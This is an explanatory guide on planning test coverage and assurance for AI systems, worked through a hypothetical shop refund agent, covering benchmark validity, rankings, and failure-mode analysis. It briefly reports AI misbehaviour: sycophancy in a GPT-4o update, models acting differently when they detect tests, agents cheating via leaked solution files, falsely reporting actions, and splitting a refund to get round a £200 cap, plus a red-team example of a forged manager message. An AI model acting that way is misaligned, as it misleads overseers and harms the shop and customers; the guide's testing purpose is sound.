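# Planning test coverage and arguing assurance for AI systems

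## Models, systems, benchmarks and assurance

Organisations test an AI system before they deploy it, and careful ones keep testing it afterwards. Because nobody can try every input, someone has to choose which tests to run, work out how much of the range of possible failures the tests cover, and decide what claims the results justify. The last step is part of assurance, a safety engineering term for justified confidence that a stated claim about a system holds.

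### A model and the system around it

A model is the trained network. A language model, for instance, takes in text and produces more text. Customers usually use a model as part of an AI system, which is the whole product in use: the model plus its written instructions, data sources, tools, filters and any people who check the work.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, shows how the same weakness can appear differently in a model and in a system built on it. Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, which a customer may act on. Systems that can take actions can fail in other ways too, and the guide lists paying the wrong refund, falsely reporting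 an action as done and exceeding permitted limits. Tests of the model alone will miss most of these failures because it has no refund policy to misstate and cannot issue refunds.

Suppose an online shop runs a refund agent. "Agent" is the usual word for a system that acts through software tools as well as writing text. When a customer complains in a chat that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent reads the order, exchanges messages with the customer, and can refund up to £200 without a person's approval. Larger refunds go to the shop's staff. The agent handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. The shop rents the model from an outside provider and has built the rest: the instructions containing its refund rules, the link to the order database, the payment tool with its £200 cap, a filter that blocks messages containing another customer's details, and a team that takes over difficult cases.

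The invented agent closely resembles the one in the retail section of *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated customer-service environment. That section has an order database, a set of tools and a written policy, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces. Under the policy, the agent must verify the customer's identity, even when the customer supplies an account number. Before changing an order, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes. It may not make up information or procedures, and it may hand the customer over to a person only when the request falls outside its powers. We will suppose that the shop's agent works under the same rules.

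A small test can also miss errors that the live agent would make many times. If an error occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a tester who tries 200 conversations has about a 2% chance of seeing it. The live agent, handling about a million conversations a month, would make it about 100 times a month.

### Benchmark, failure mode, scope, coverage, assurance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models or systems. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) divide a classic benchmark into four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset partly held back for evaluation, a metric, and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, where the problem is to read a handwritten digit from a small greyscale image. The metric is the share of digits read correctly, and current methods reach about 99.87%.

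The closest benchmark for the refund agent is the retail section of τ-bench. Each task gives a simulated customer instructions that the agent cannot see, written tightly enough that the policy allows only one outcome. After the conversation, the scoring compares the agent's changes to the order database with the correct ones. *τ-bench* acknowledges that an agent may still get full marks if it breaks the policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's confirmation. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue more generally that a score at best measures performance on one dataset and one problem. Any larger conclusion needs added assumptions, including construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures.

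A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can go wrong, described so that a test can look for it. "Pays a refund on an order that the shop has already refunded" is specific enough, because a tester can set up such an order and watch what happens, whereas "poor service" is too vague. Money errors deserve an early place on the shop's list. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on simulated airline customer-service tasks and sorted the rule violations by kind. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. Another language model judged the violations, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain, but the ranking held across the models.

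Operating scope means the users, tasks and conditions a system is meant for. The refund agent's scope covers the shop's own customers asking through the chat window about their own orders, with refunds of up to £200. A trade buyer disputing a £5,000 shipment is outside that scope, but the agent will still receive such messages and must hand them over correctly.

Coverage is the share of a stated space that a set of tests has exercised. The space may consist of risks, inputs, conditions or the internal states of a model, and each needs its own measure. If a team lists 40 failure modes and tests for 30 of them, coverage of the list is 75%. That figure does not account for failure modes missing from the list.

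Assurance always concerns a particular claim. "The refund agent is safe" is harder to support or refute with evidence than "Fewer than one conversation in 10,000 ends in a wrong refund, for customers and orders within the operating scope". The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, adopts a definition from David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation. He defines a system as assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. Whether a system is assured therefore depends on who has to be satisfied, how much confidence the stakes require, and how much the evidence supports. The shop's head of customer service might accept a level of evidence for £200 refunds that a bank's regulator would reject for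 mortgages. Tate describes testing as "the activity that produces the evidence that completes the needed assurance arguments". Test results are one input to an assurance case, a written argument that a system meets a claim in a given use.

### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over unchanged

The basic method of software testing is to fix an input, write down the correct output, run the program and compare its output with the correct one. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, illustrates this with an online checkout. A customer adds an item to the basket and pays, and the order then either exists or does not. One run is enough because another will give the same result.

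The refund agent comes with no such guarantee. Language models usually choose each next piece of text with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. Setting the temperature to zero removes this deliberate randomness, but some variation remains. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) attributes this to factors such as hardware arithmetic and how servers group requests into batches.

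To measure how much outcomes vary, Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline service tasks and 165 general-assistant tasks five times each, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it. Each task's consistency score was (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, because the outcome is the same every time. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Average consistency was low for all the models, and the newest did not reliably do better. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, but that part includes customer service with refunds.

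For the shop, a single pass is weak evidence. Suppose the agent handles claims for a missing parcel correctly four times in five. One test has an 80% chance of passing, and if it does, the tester will probably move on. The chance that five independent runs all pass is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for repeated runs, with extra ones where results vary or mistakes are more serious, and for setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

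It is also hard to define a correct output. Testers call whatever supplies the right answer an oracle. "We've sent £30 back to your card" and "Your £30 refund is on its way" would both be acceptable, as would many other sentences, so comparing the output with one stored reply would fail good answers. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of testing methods, adds that the requirements themselves are often loose. A tester who knows only that a system should be "helpful" cannot determine whether a curt but accurate refusal should pass.

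The wording of the refund agent's reply is open-ended, but a simple comparison with the payment record shows whether it paid £30. The £200 cap is ordinary code, so a fixed check can test that too. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) argues that abandoning traditional methods altogether is neither realistic nor necessary, and the refund agent supports this view. Fixed checks can cover the money and the permissions, while people, or a second model acting as a grader, have to judge the language.

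Behaviour can also change after testing, because the shop rents its model and the provider replaces models on its own timetable. Microsoft, in the documentation for its cloud AI service, promises customers at least two weeks' notice before a new version of an OpenAI model becomes the default, although Badagi and colleagues describe such updates as silent. Customers can decline automatic upgrades, but their deployment then stops working when the model is retired, so the shop can delay the change but not avoid it. Microsoft also warns that behaviour may differ after an upgrade and advises customers to test again. Advance notice is useful, but the shop cannot learn from it which refund conversations will go differently.

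Providers may not know either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standard evaluations had generally looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process tracked it, so more runs of the existing tests would not have filled this gap in coverage.

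The shop can cause the same problem itself by rewriting its prompts. Commey added generic rules of good conduct to the prompts of two small models and reran the same tests. In the worst case, a task that required answers to follow supplied documents and cite them, passes fell from 26 out of 30 to 9 out of 30. Tighter instructions about output format, however, improved both models at extracting data. The test suites and models were small, so these results are weak evidence of how often such reversals happen. But they show that a sensible-looking edit can invalidate an earlier test result, which is a good reason to tie every result to a particular version of the whole system.

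### Where the two traditions come from

According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), buyers first used benchmark programs to decide which computer to purchase. In the 1980s the method spread to speech recognition and machine translation with backing from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had funded years of ambitious promises and wanted to know whether the technology was improving. DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same concrete problem with the same public data, and the scoring uses data that the competing programs have not seen. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, traces the field's habit of treating a dataset as a benchmark to this period, particularly to a DARPA-funded speech collection called TIMIT and a public repository of datasets set up by a graduate student, David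 Aha. The method suited a funder comparing research groups, but it did not have to establish whether any of the programs was fit to use.

Assurance grew out of accidents. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces it to the British safety rules that followed the Windscale nuclear accident of the late 1950s. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety case, an assurance case about safety, to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) follows safety cases through six British industries, including civil aviation. Offshore oil adopted them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and a military standard made them an essential part of defence procurement in 1996. In each industry the operator had to persuade a sceptical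 outsider that it understood the risks and had them under control. Sujan and colleagues also report complaints that safety cases have at times turned into box-ticking.

The two communities still judge performance by different standards. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich as saying that machine learning has generally looked at average-case accuracy and safety engineering at the worst case. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts 97% accuracy, the best result it cites on a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with the error rate of one in a billion that safety-critical systems commonly have to meet. At 1,000,000 conversations a month, the refund agent would fail 30,000 times a month with 97% accuracy, and about once in 83 years with an error rate of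 one in a billion. Most shops selling kettles would need a failure rate between the two.

Since 2024, AI developers and government institutes have been adopting the safety case for the most capable models. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think these AI versions leave out much of the original method. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step in showing this. In their view, AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests in which a finished model doesn't misbehave. By that standard, the argument for the refund agent should include both its test scores and the £200 cap that the shop built into the payment tool before any testing.

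## What one benchmark score can support

Suppose the shop is choosing a model for its refund agent and finds one that scores 92% on a customer-service benchmark. To conclude from that number that the agent is fit to handle refunds, the shop has to accept five premises:

- The tasks measure the quality the shop cares about.
- The tasks resemble the conversations the agent will have.
- The average leaves out nothing that matters.
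- Earlier exposure to the test did not inflate the score.
- The system that customers will use is the one that took the test.

Any one of these can be false while the other four are true, and the conclusion needs all five.

### Whether the tasks measure the right thing

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks establish construct validity. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword, then to 522 with a language model. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

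Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so these percentages are approximate.

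BBQ is labeled a benchmark for social bias, but the label can mislead because accuracy on it can also depend on how well a model reasons. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. AI companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

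A flawed scoring rule can also make a score misleading. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main metric, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records caught). In the current version, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that this program would outrank five of the 21 models they tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Similarly, a refund agent that rejected every claim would get full marks on a test with only improper claims, so the shop has to include valid claims too.

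Even well-chosen tasks may be unlike real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only constructed ones. They give the example of a mathematics exam written for students without calculators, which uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's good mark on that exam does not predict how it will do with larger numbers. Similarly, if every simulated customer in a benchmark has one complaint about one order, the shop learns little from the score about how the agent would handle someone disputing two orders at once.

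The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, advises evaluators in its guide *Best Practice* to match the prompts, interaction style and difficulty of real use as far as is practical. The guide also warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. A model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning it.

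According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accuracy figures do not replicate even between similar datasets, though the ranking of models often does. A benchmark score of 92% therefore does not predict that the shop's agent will handle 92% of conversations correctly.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose the benchmark has ten categories of 100 items, and one category covers unauthorised payouts, where a customer asks for money that the policy does not allow. Two refund agents each score 92%, so each misses 80 of the 1,000 items. Agent A misses 8 items in every category, while Agent B misses 80 items on unauthorised payouts and none in the other nine categories. Despite their equal scores, A turns down 92% of the unauthorised payout requests and B turns down 20%.

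If one conversation in 1,000 involved an improper request, the shop would receive 1,000 such requests a month. Agent A would pay 80 of them and Agent B 800 if their benchmark rates carried over to live use. The £200 cap would limit the shop's monthly losses from these payments to £16,000 with A and £160,000 with B.

B would also make far fewer mistakes in total, 800 in a million conversations compared with about 80,000 for A. Weighting the categories by how often they occur in real life would therefore make B look much better without exposing the problem. The one-in-1,000 rate will probably rise, because people who get money out of the agent will come back and may tell others.

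An average treats every item as equally important, but the shop's losses depend on which items an agent gets wrong. The International Network recommends mean accuracy for judging typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. The shop needs at least the ten category scores, and it might well reject both agents after seeing them.

### Prior exposure, and the system tested

Models learn from web text, which may contain a benchmark's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model may also have trained on similar material without seeing the test itself. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed harder for the exam.

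*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) measured how much unequal preparation affects benchmark rankings by giving 61 models the same training before each of 24 benchmarks. Rank agreement is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order reverses the other. With the same training, average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and it improved for 274 of 276 pairs of benchmarks. A good part of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore came from differences in preparation.

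General practice on refund conversations will still help the agent when it serves the shop's customers, but memorised answers to particular test items will not. Keeping test items private helps prevent memorisation, though agents can also cheat during a test by looking up the answers online or finding solution files left in the test environment.

A benchmark can also become so easy that it no longer separates good models from one another, which evaluators call saturation. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95 on a benchmark called Anthropic Red Team, while no model scored that high on any of three other safety benchmarks. Scores of 0.957 and 0.999 look similar, but the first means 43 failures per thousand and the second means one. Someone worried about failures should therefore look at how far each score on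 a saturated benchmark falls short of perfect.

The remaining premise is that the shop's customers will use the same system that was tested. The shop's prompt, the provider's updates and the test's set-up can each undermine this premise. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) notes that random variation alone can move a score by 1 to 3 points from run to run, and that different testing software can move it by more than 5. Providers may also serve the same model with different input length limits, or store its numbers less precisely to reduce computation.

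Desai and colleagues saw this when they compared their results with those from HELM, a large public evaluation suite. On ten shared benchmarks the model rankings agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. On four others, where models had to write an answer in an exact form, the average was only 0.25, probably because HELM showed the models worked examples first and Desai and colleagues did not. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both sets of results. Still, a shop's prompt will differ from a benchmark's by more than a few worked examples.

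The difference can favour the shop, because its £200 cap and message filter would stop some errors that the bare model makes. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the International Network's members agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems, but have not settled on how to do it.

### Safety scores and general capability

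Choosing a model with a high score on a safety benchmark might not help a shop avoid these difficulties, because there was already reason in 2024 to doubt that such scores measured something separate from general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gathered results for 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. From these they computed a capabilities score, the weighted combination of results along which the models differed most, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then measured the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark.

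MT-Bench, which was commonly used to test alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous answers. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the two alignment tests were about as close to general capability as ordinary capability tests were. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. But both tests measure which answers people prefer, and people naturally prefer competent answers, so the result is weaker evidence about tests of specific harms. Ren and colleagues also pointed out that a low correlation with capability does not make a safety benchmark good.

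In later work, Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks under the same label. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests often agreed only weakly with one another. The scoring method partly explained these results, since two benchmarks that both used a language model as the judge resembled each other more than two that shared a concept. Weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several separate things, but it does mean that a buyer cannot substitute one bias score for another.

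Wang and colleagues tested that kind of substitution for agents, using 18 models released in 2024 and 2025. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score on AgentHarm. That score is one minus the share of a harmful task the agent completes, so a model too weak to finish the task gets credit just as one that refuses does. Llama-3.1-8B also had the worst score on R-Judge for recognising harmless records, getting only 4% of them right.

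The same study includes a warning about small samples. Among seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the relationship disappeared (+0.02). Wang and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge did better on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to the benchmark closest to the refund agent. After allowing for that knowledge, they detected no link between any of the three safety scores and success on those tasks, although with about 20 models they could have detected only a strong one.

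### Rankings built from many tasks

Many benchmarks now combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, in the hope that breadth will make up for the weaknesses of any single test. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats such a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only the order of the models on each task and rank each model by how often it beats the others.

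Rankings of the latter kind fall under Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting. It shows that with at least three tasks and three models, no rule can meet four reasonable conditions at once:

- No single task dictates the whole ranking.
- A model that wins on every task ranks above the one it beats.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The rule works for every possible pattern of task results.

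Ranking models by counting wins violates the condition that the order of two models should depend only on those two. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called A, B and C, to which they add a fourth, D.

| Number of tasks | Order before D joins | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

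Before D joins, A and B each have 10 head-to-head wins and C has 7, so A and B tie for first. D loses to B on all nine tasks but beats A on three. This gives B 19 wins and A 16 (the paper prints 17, an error that does not change the order). B is now ahead of A, although the order of A and B is unchanged on every task.

This also happens with real models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by combining accuracy, speed and answer length. They found that in 44 subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others. In world history, the added model finished last, but including it moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, below GPT-3.5.

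Averaging scores avoids this problem but has a related one. Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's answers with random ones, which keeps the order of the models on that task but shrinks the gaps between them, so the task counts for less in the average. They searched for the combination of such changes that would alter the final ranking most. The combination they found reversed the order of 54% of all pairs of models on OpenLLM, whose tasks rank models very differently, and 12% on SuperGLUE, whose tasks rank them similarly. Across the benchmarks that average scores, disagreement between task rankings and sensitivity to these changes had a correlation of 0.96.

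If all the tasks rank the models the same way, changing their weights makes no difference, but the extra tasks also add little information. The winner depends on the weights when the tasks disagree. These are worst cases found by a deliberate search, and everyday changes would have less effect.

*BenchScope* (2026) reports an extreme case of disagreement between two tests. Among 188 models from a public leaderboard, scores on a mathematics test and a test of reasoning about stories had a correlation of −0.64. A ranking that weights the two tests equally has a correlation of only 0.42 with each, and giving one test more weight makes the ranking a worse guide to the other. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the correlation between the tests was positive, at about 0.5, so the disagreement depended on which models were compared.

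Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting across measures does give a consistent ranking if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. This condition held for every MMLU subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. A benchmark's makers can check for it before they publish a ranking, but even a perfectly stable ranking only gives the order of the models.

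### What benchmarks do well

For many purposes people need a ranking of models, and benchmarks supply one with little effort. The tasks already exist, a computer usually does the grading, every model faces the same questions, and anyone with access can run the test again. The rankings can also hold up surprisingly well when the data changes. Researchers built the ImageNot dataset from noisy web data and made it as different as they could from ImageNet, the leading image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, while matching its size. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay reports that when the researchers trained the main models of that period on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

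Scores on different language-model benchmarks also tend to rise and fall together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* puts the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks at 0.73, and the median is nearly as high for pairs from different subjects (0.68) as for pairs from the same subject (0.79). A few results can therefore predict many others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 published scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, but more than three-quarters of the possible combinations of model and benchmark had no score. They found that two underlying numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the variation in scores on benchmarks that the models shared. From a model's scores on five benchmarks, their method predicted its other published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. This could save considerable time and money for a developer who would otherwise run more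 than 40 benchmarks, which can take several days and cost thousands of dollars.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing very unequal models. A model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between a benchmark's subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after accounting for model size. A shop will usually compare models of similar age and price, where the agreement is weaker.

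Agreement also weakens as the tasks get more specific. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers benchmarks for agents, found that one underlying factor explained 67.1% of the variation in results for whole benchmarks but only 32.0% for individual tasks. The variation that general ability doesn't explain may matter to a buyer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, borderline pattern in which models were good at working as agents but weak at vision and mathematics. A shop that wants an agent to handle refunds might prefer such a model to one with a higher overall score.

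The defence of benchmarks mostly holds when they are used to choose between models. If the shop has 20 candidates, a few well-chosen scores can reasonably cut the list to three. Badagi and colleagues likewise say that benchmarks help a company select a model, but that tests in its own domain determine whether the product is ready.

The defence fails when the shop wants to limit a particular harm. Suppose it will accept a wrong refund in at most one conversation in 10,000, or 0.01%. A typical prediction error of 3.93 percentage points is nearly 400 times as large. Greater precision would not be enough either, because correlations describe how models compare with one another. If every model on the market paid out when a customer forged a message from the shop's manager, all the benchmarks could rank the same model first, and that model would still pay out. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a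 benchmark is still useful when its score is predictable, since running it can show where a model fails.

### From a score to a planned programme

The shop needs a planned test programme to set such a limit. A test programme differs from a benchmark score in the question it addresses, how people choose the tests, and the form of the result.

| | One benchmark score | Planned test programme |
|---|---|---|
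| Question | How does this model compare with others on these tasks? | How might this system fail in this use, and are those failures rare or mild enough to accept? |
| Choice of tests | The benchmark's makers choose once, for everybody. | The shop works from its own list of failure modes and tests more where errors cost more. |
| Result | One number, usually an average | A separate result for each failure mode, with the amount of testing, the uncertainty, the version tested and a list of what nobody tested |

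According to the UK AI Security Institute, the International Network's members agree on two of these habits: evaluators should state what they are testing for before they begin, and they should report each evaluation separately. A programme can still include benchmarks, and τ-bench's retail tasks would be a sensible early check for the refund agent.

The shop's entry for unauthorised payouts might show that three of 2,000 attempts to obtain money against the policy succeeded on the version of the system that the shop plans to release. If the shop had decided beforehand to accept no more than one success in 1,000 attempts, this version would miss the target, whatever its average across the other categories.

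## Listing what can go wrong, and how much of it current tests reach

A test programme can give a separate result for each failure mode only if someone has listed them. The shop can build its list from laws and policies, from past failures, or from an analysis of how the refund agent works. Each source reveals failures that the others tend to miss.

### Working down from laws and policies

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* presents a taxonomy of risks that researchers built from eight government policies in the EU, the US and China and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They read every line themselves instead of relying on a language model, which might have hallucinated. They noted each risk that a document explicitly mentioned and merged those that differed only in wording. For example, OpenAI and Google both restricted using their models for legal, medical and financial advice,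 so these became shared entries. Google's policy for its Gemma models also named accounting and government services, which no other developer's policy did, so these got their own entries.

The result has 314 specific risks in 45 categories. The categories are sorted into 16 larger groups, and those groups into four broad areas: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

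A list like this lets a company show which rule each test addresses, but it also reflects the concerns of whoever wrote the rules. Some entries come from Chinese policies against "subverting state power", and the researchers say that making companies avoid some of these risks amounts to censorship. The company documents mostly tell users what they may not do with a model, so they are unlikely to list failures such as an AI issuing a duplicate refund. Only six of the 13 sets of company policies explicitly discussed AI operating other systems unsafely, while more than ten covered each of the main security categories. The researchers also left out the frameworks that companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

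The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice covers more of that ground. It is voluntary, and the European Commission describes its safety and security chapter as dealing with risks from the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the text. An appendix lists 14 capabilities, meaning things a model can do, such as evading human oversight or automating AI research. It also lists ten propensities, meaning things a model tends to do, such as hallucinating, discriminating or acting without reasonable regard to legal duties. These are possible sources of four named risks:

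- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The appendix describes its lists of sources as non-exhaustive. The chapter applies to the company that makes the shop's model, if the model is advanced enough, and places no duties on the shop. But the shop can still borrow items from it, such as discrimination and disregard for legal duties, which belong on a list for a system that decides who gets a refund.

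### Working up from incidents

A company whose system is already running can look for failures in its records. The shop might take 500 conversations that ended in a complaint, a disputed card payment or a transfer to staff, and sort them by what went wrong. If the agent is new, records of how human staff handled refunds are a reasonable start. The Code has signatories track serious incidents, because the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time anyone notices one. It also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For the shop, a near miss might be a £900 refund that the agent tried to send and that only the payment tool's cap blocked.

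Some failures leave little or no trace in the records. Customers who get too much money seldom complain. When a customer with a valid claim gives up after two refusals, the conversation is short and polite and looks like a success. The shop should therefore also read a random sample of conversations that nobody complained about.

Red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail, can find problems before customers do. Badagi and colleagues recommend it alongside open-ended trials meant to find new kinds of failure rather than confirm known ones. Testers need to rewrite each finding as a general failure mode before adding it to the list. For example, "The agent paid when I typed a message pretending to be Karen from head office" describes a single attack and could become "Treats a claim of authority in a customer's message as approval," which a tester can try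 in 50 different wordings.

### Analysing the refund agent

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method, the analyst goes through a system part by part and asks how each part could fail, what would follow, how serious that would be and how anyone would notice. The shop's payment tool, for instance, might send a refund and then time out before confirming it. The agent would treat the refund as failed and try again, and the customer would be refunded twice. One remedy is to give each refund a unique reference number, so that the tool rejects the second attempt.

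FMEA starts from a faulty part. According to a glossary from itemis, a vendor of engineering software, a purely fault-based analysis misses hazards that have no clear fault. Suppose a customer has a £450 claim and the agent pays it as three refunds of £150. The payment tool and the £200 cap, which checks one payment at a time, both worked correctly. But the shop wanted a person to approve any refund above £200, and nobody approved this one.

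Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for failures of this kind by treating safety as a control problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses that the AIs in a system may create a hazard even when every one of them operates exactly as trained. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), people have only recently started to apply STPA to the most capable AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes the method's four stages in general terms. For the refund agent, they might go as follows.

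1. **Name the losses and the hazards.** The shop wants to avoid losing money, depriving customers of money they are owed, exposing private information, and leaving customers in danger from a faulty product. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to one of these losses, such as "the shop has refunded more than the customer paid".
2. **Draw the control structure.** A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. The shop's staff control the agent through its instructions and by taking over cases. The agent controls refunds through the payment tool. Its feedback consists of the order record, the tool's replies and the customer's messages.
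3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each action a controller can perform and asks when it would cause a hazard.
4. **Write loss scenarios.** These explain how each unsafe action could come about.

For the third stage, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies a checklist to a system whose language models call outside software. The checklist covers six ways an action can fail: it may be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The agent's three main actions are paying a refund, sending a message and handing a case to staff, so there are 18 combinations to consider. Some of these yield nothing useful, and others yield more than one failure.

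The severities below are the shop's own judgements of how bad a single occurrence of each failure would be. "Critical" means the shop could not undo the harm. "High" means the loss could exceed £200 or someone could exploit the failure repeatedly. "Medium" means the loss is at most £200 and the shop can put it right. The ratings exclude frequency because the shop does not know it before testing.

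| Failure mode | Checklist item | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals another customer's details | Message incorrect | Critical |
| Refunds a dangerous product without alerting staff | Handover absent | Critical |
| Splits a claim above £200 into smaller refunds | Refund prolonged | High |
| Pays a claim that the policy does not allow | Refund incorrect | High |
| Pays before verifying the customer's identity | Refund out of sequence | High |
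| Refunds an order that the shop has already refunded | Refund prolonged | Medium |
| Gives no refund on a valid claim | Refund absent | Medium |
| Tells the customer that a refund has gone through before the payment succeeds | Message mistimed | Medium |
| Refunds one of two damaged items and ends the conversation | Refund stopped early | Medium |

The dangerous product shows why the fourth stage is worth doing. A customer writes that a £30 kettle caught fire. The agent's rules let it hand a customer over only when the request is outside its powers, and a £30 refund is within them. The agent checks the order, gets the customer's agreement, pays the right amount and closes the case. It has followed every rule, but nobody at the shop learns that other customers' kettles may catch fire too. The shop has to change the rule, because a more capable model would still follow the existing one.

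Analysts can turn a hazard into a requirement by inverting it. For example, "The agent has paid more than £200 on a claim without approval" becomes "Refunds on one claim must not total more than £200 without a person's approval". The payment tool can enforce this limit by adding up earlier refunds on the claim, and a tester can then try to get round it.

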